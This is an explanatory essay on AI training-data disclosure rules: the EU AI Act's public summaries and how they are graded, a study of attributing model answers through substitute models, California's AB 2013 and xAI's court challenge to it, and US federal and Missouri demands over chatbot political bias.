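The European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The summary is meant to make training data more transparent and to help people such as copyright holders exercise their rights, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. These aims don't include explaining a model's answers.

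Providers fill in a template, which the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) describes as a "common minimal baseline". For each kind of data, they choose one of three size ranges. The highest range for text is "more than 10 trillion tokens", and OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI ticked it for their recent models. Providers also describe their sources, including public datasets, licensed data, crawled websites, user data and text written by other models.

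OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) names one public dataset, the web archive Common Crawl. In the field for the most relevant domain names, OpenAI lists categories such as "legal and government resources" and "community and general-interest sites". Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists types of site in the same field and adds that they include addresses ending in .com, .org and .net. SpaceXAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026) names one site, X, which is the company's own platform. SpaceXAI was formerly called xAI.

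These documents still offer a few leads to someone investigating a chatbot's opinions. For example, OpenAI says it used GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 to generate training data for GPT-6 Astra. A political habit could spread through such text, as the goblin habit seems to have done. But OpenAI doesn't disclose which subjects the text covers or how much of it there is.

SpaceXAI's summary of its training data lists posts from X, conversations with Grok, material from its human tutors, and text generated by Grok 4.3 and unspecified "other models". The Decoder has suggested that Grok leaned left because it had learned from competitors' outputs. The summary neither confirms nor rules this out, because the "other models" could be SpaceXAI's own.

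Anthropic mentions "prompts and preference data used during reinforcement learning" only as a type of text in the corpus. The template has no field for what the preferences were.

Researchers at Trinity College Dublin and Mozilla have graded the summaries with a method described by Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*. By early December 2026, AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* had found 80 summaries and graded 64 of them. Its grades for a selection of models were:

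| Model | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Baguettotron and Monad (Pleias) | A+ | A+ |
| Apertus (Swiss AI Initiative) | A | A+ |
| Gemini 3 Pro | C+ | C |
| GPT-6 Astra | C+ | D+ |
| Grok 4.5 | C | C |
| Claude Opus 5 | C | D+ |

The lab found no summary for another 46 models that it thinks need one, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.7 Flash. It calls this list preliminary. AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) acknowledges that OpenAI's summary for GPT-5.6 Luna might legally cover Sol if Luna is the base model. The grades also reflect the lab's own reading of the law. The EU's AI Office has been able to enforce the requirement since 2 August 2026 and is investigating whether providers comply. Those that don't could be fined.

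The lab criticises Google for publishing one document for a whole family of models, even where the models' training differs significantly, and most providers for not identifying which version of Common Crawl they used. Common Crawl regularly publishes new versions, so outsiders can't check whether a particular page was included. This matters a great deal to a newspaper that wants to know whether a company copied its articles, but probably less for explaining a general political lean, since the open web corpora that Ceron and colleagues compared expressed almost the same positions.

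Even a complete list of domains wouldn't explain why a chatbot gave a particular answer about taxes. If OpenAI disclosed that it had crawled the websites of a trade union and a free-market institute, readers still wouldn't know how much of each site remained after filtering, how often it was repeated in training, or which answers raters later preferred. The template doesn't require reward definitions, checkpoints or system prompts. At best, a top-rated summary would let researchers survey similar text for political slant.

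### Attribution through a substitute model

Without a chatbot's weights, outsiders can test its answers, but they need another model to estimate which training documents influenced them. They could train a substitute on the same data and use it to score the documents, though the scores might not hold for the commercial model.

Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints*, using small models whose weights they had. They trained substitute models on the same data as a target model and used the substitutes to calculate influence scores with TRAK, a gradient-based method. They then retrained the target on 50 random subsets of the data and checked how well the scores predicted the ranking of its outputs. As in the test of STRIDE, a perfect method would score 1.

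| Target | Substitute | Size compared with target | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, text | GPT-2 | 100% | 0.169 |
| GPT-2, text | DistilGPT2 | 66% | 0.165 |
| GPT-2, text | TinyStories-GPT2-3M | 3% | 0.104 |
| ResNet-9, images | ResNet-9 | 100% | 0.324 |
| ResNet-9, images | ResNet-9-Deep | 228% | 0.277 |
| ResNet-9, images | ResNet-18 | 231% | 0.099 |
| ResNet-9, images | Logistic regression | 0.1% | 0.054 |

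A substitute model with a design similar to the target's worked nearly as well as a copy of the target, even when the substitute was smaller. The main problem was a mismatch in design. ResNet-18 is almost the same size as ResNet-9-Deep, but its result was barely a third as good.

Zhang, Deng and colleagues conclude that outsiders need to know the target's "architecture family", such as ResNet or transformer. The image results suggest that they need to know more, because ResNet-18 belongs to the same broad family as ResNet-9 and still did badly. Commercial chatbots are almost certainly transformers, but a substitute that is also a transformer may not be a close enough match. The text experiment doesn't show whether it is, because every substitute was a version of GPT-2.

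The researchers also trained substitutes to match the target's outputs, as an outsider might try to do with ChatGPT. The outputs became more alike, but the attribution results hardly changed, going from 0.099 to 0.105 for ResNet-18. An outsider can therefore copy a chatbot's opinion about taxes without learning which training data led to it.

Because the test retrains the target repeatedly, a good result means that the scores predict how models of that type respond to their data on average. Zhang, Deng and colleagues point out that this doesn't show whether a substitute would reproduce the scores of one particular model, such as the chatbot someone is investigating.

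In a further test, scores from a GPT-2 that had not yet trained on the texts in question did slightly better than scores from one that had, at 0.182 against 0.161. This helps researchers with little computing power. But the scores may mostly reflect which texts would help any such model rather than what the target model learned from them, which would be a problem for someone tracing an opinion.

The biggest obstacle is that outsiders don't have the complete training dataset. The researchers assume in their experiments that they do, and defend this partly by pointing to the AI Act's summaries. But nobody could rebuild GPT-6 Astra's corpus from a summary that names "Common Crawl" and lists categories. The substitute model would also need the target's post-training, which may be the real source of the opinion.

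### California's law and xAI's challenge

California's training data law, AB 2013, has required developers to post a "high-level summary" of their datasets since 1 January 2026. It covers systems released to Californians since 2022 and lists 12 topics for the summary, including the datasets' sources or owners, their size and purpose, and whether they contain copyrighted or personal material. The law sets no penalties of its own, so the state would probably enforce it under its unfair competition law, according to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026).

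OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* covers all of the company's systems in a few paragraphs. The datasets contain "trillions of tokens", some of the data may be protected by copyright, and OpenAI processes the data with "a variety of techniques". The page doesn't name any datasets. It dates the start of data collection to about 2018, while OpenAI's European summary for GPT-6 Astra lists a crawling period starting in about March 2013, before the company existed. The earlier date may refer to pages that someone else collected, but OpenAI doesn't explain the discrepancy.

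Anthropic's first disclosure was similarly general, according to PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026). If disclosures this general satisfy California's law, developers can comply with it while explaining even less about a chatbot's opinions than the European summaries do.

xAI sued to block the law in December 2025. It called AB 2013 a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). The company argues that the law violates the First Amendment by compelling it to speak, that the wording is too vague, and that forced disclosure would take its property without compensation.

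In March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend California's AI training-transparency law while xAI's case proceeds. He treated the required training-data summaries as probably commercial speech, which states can regulate more freely than political speech. He also criticised xAI's "resort to generalizations and hypotheticals", according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026). Training datasets could be trade secrets in principle, but xAI had not shown how its datasets differed from competitors' in ways that deserved protection, according to Mondaq's *When Courts Become The Regulator*.

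The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, heard xAI's appeal on 18 November. Atkins (2026) reports in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law* that the judges appeared sceptical of xAI's challenge and cited recent decisions upholding disclosure laws on drug prices and climate change. The court had not ruled by 28 November. Its ruling will decide only whether California can enforce the law against xAI while the case continues, and will not settle the constitutional questions.

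### Federal neutrality rules and the Missouri demand

The European and Californian rules require disclosures about data, while a US executive order of July 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, concerns models' answers. It tells federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles, "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". Under the second, developers must not intentionally encode partisan judgments in a model's answers unless the user asks for those judgments or can readily see them. The order applies only to government purchases.

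A vendor can show that it is open about such judgments by disclosing its system prompt, specifications or evaluations. In December 2025, the White House budget office followed with guidance telling agencies to ask vendors for basic documents, such as an acceptable-use policy and a description of the model. Agencies may also request more about training and bias tests, but the guidance discourages them from demanding a model's weights.

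A system prompt could explain some opinionated answers that a training summary can't. If the prompt included an instruction to support higher taxes, an agency that saw it would find the cause immediately. But the agency doesn't have to publish the documents it gets from the vendor. The word "intentionally" also leaves a large gap in the rule, because a vendor could comply honestly and still sell a model that picked up an unintended left lean in training.

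In July 2025, Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, wrote to Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta after a conservative media group reported that chatbots had ranked Donald Trump last among recent presidents on antisemitism. Microsoft's Copilot had reportedly refused to rank the presidents. Bailey suggested that the companies might be deceiving consumers and demanded internal records about any deliberate curation of their chatbots' answers.

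Internal records could show that a company deliberately instructed its chatbot to give the ranking. They would be much less useful if the ranking came from associations learned in training, because there may be no documents about those. A company with no relevant documents could look as if it were hiding something, while its chatbot kept giving the same answer. A single forced ranking also can't establish that the chatbot had a stance.

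### The arguments over disclosure

California told the Ninth Circuit that training summaries help people compare systems and see where the systems' biases might come from, which it called "an important governmental interest" (Weld, 2026, *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*). Two AI policy and safety organisations and several prominent researchers filed a brief arguing that nobody can meaningfully assess a model without basic information about its data (MLex, 2026, *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law*). Ceron and colleagues also want policymakers to require data transparency so researchers can use training data to monitor models.

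*What Data Was Your AI Trained On?* (Whitmer and Rashkovich, 2026) compares AB 2013 to an ingredient label. A label helps someone with a peanut allergy because they know what peanuts will do to them, but a user who reads that a model learned from "publicly available data" can't predict what it will say about taxes. The paper's stronger example is the discovery of child sexual abuse material in a widely used image dataset. The researchers who found it could examine the dataset itself, so their discovery supports access to data more than it supports summaries.

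xAI's main objection concerns trade secrets. Even a partial account of its sources, it argues, could show rivals what data to collect. Mondaq replies that OpenAI and Anthropic posted their disclosures without apparent difficulty. But those disclosures are so vague that they only show vague disclosure to be harmless. xAI's worry about a stricter reading is more reasonable, because the law doesn't specify how much detail is enough. At the hearing, Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends.

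A provider could instead give independent auditors confidential access to its preference data and rewards. This would be more useful for explaining a political stance than a public list of websites, and rivals wouldn't see the data. But the public would have to trust the auditors, and neither the European template nor AB 2013 requires such access.

Companies also have a legal reason to stay vague, because a detailed list of sources could become evidence in a copyright case. In one case, Meta identified only nine magazine issues from a 17-year period as training material, and a federal judge called that "rather fanciful", according to Law360's *Meta's 'Fanciful' AI Training Disclosures Leave Judge Doubtful*. AI Accountability Lab found that the summaries it reviewed in August included none of the data sources disputed in current lawsuits. Using one document for both copyright enforcement and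 the study of bias gives providers a reason to withhold details that researchers need, though supporters of the European rule can fairly answer that exposing possible infringement is one of its purposes.

Manipulation is a more practical concern. If developers published exactly which sites they crawl and how they filter the text, propagandists would know where to plant material and how to get it through. Graf and colleagues estimated how much text planted in website comments would survive filtering, and a detailed description of a company's filters would make such estimates easier for anyone. But secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to check for propaganda. Waight and colleagues were able to find Chinese state media in CulturaX because the corpus is public, whereas outsiders can't search ChatGPT's training data for the same material. A developer could reduce the risk of manipulation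 by publishing its sources but not its filter settings, or by publishing them after training has finished.

The remaining objection is that officials could use disclosure to punish opinions they dislike. The Missouri demand makes this plausible, since it followed an unflattering answer about a sitting president. A company that expects such demands may adjust its chatbot to please whoever holds office and put less in writing about how it did so.

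The Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University defends free speech but supports AB 2013. In *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), it argues that courts should be more lenient towards laws that require accurate information about commercial products. AB 2013 requires the same information from every covered developer, whatever its chatbot says about presidents, which makes the law harder to use against one viewpoint. Legal experts quoted in Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* worry that a broad ruling for xAI could threaten other transparency laws. Such a ruling could also strengthen companies' defence against demands like Missouri's.
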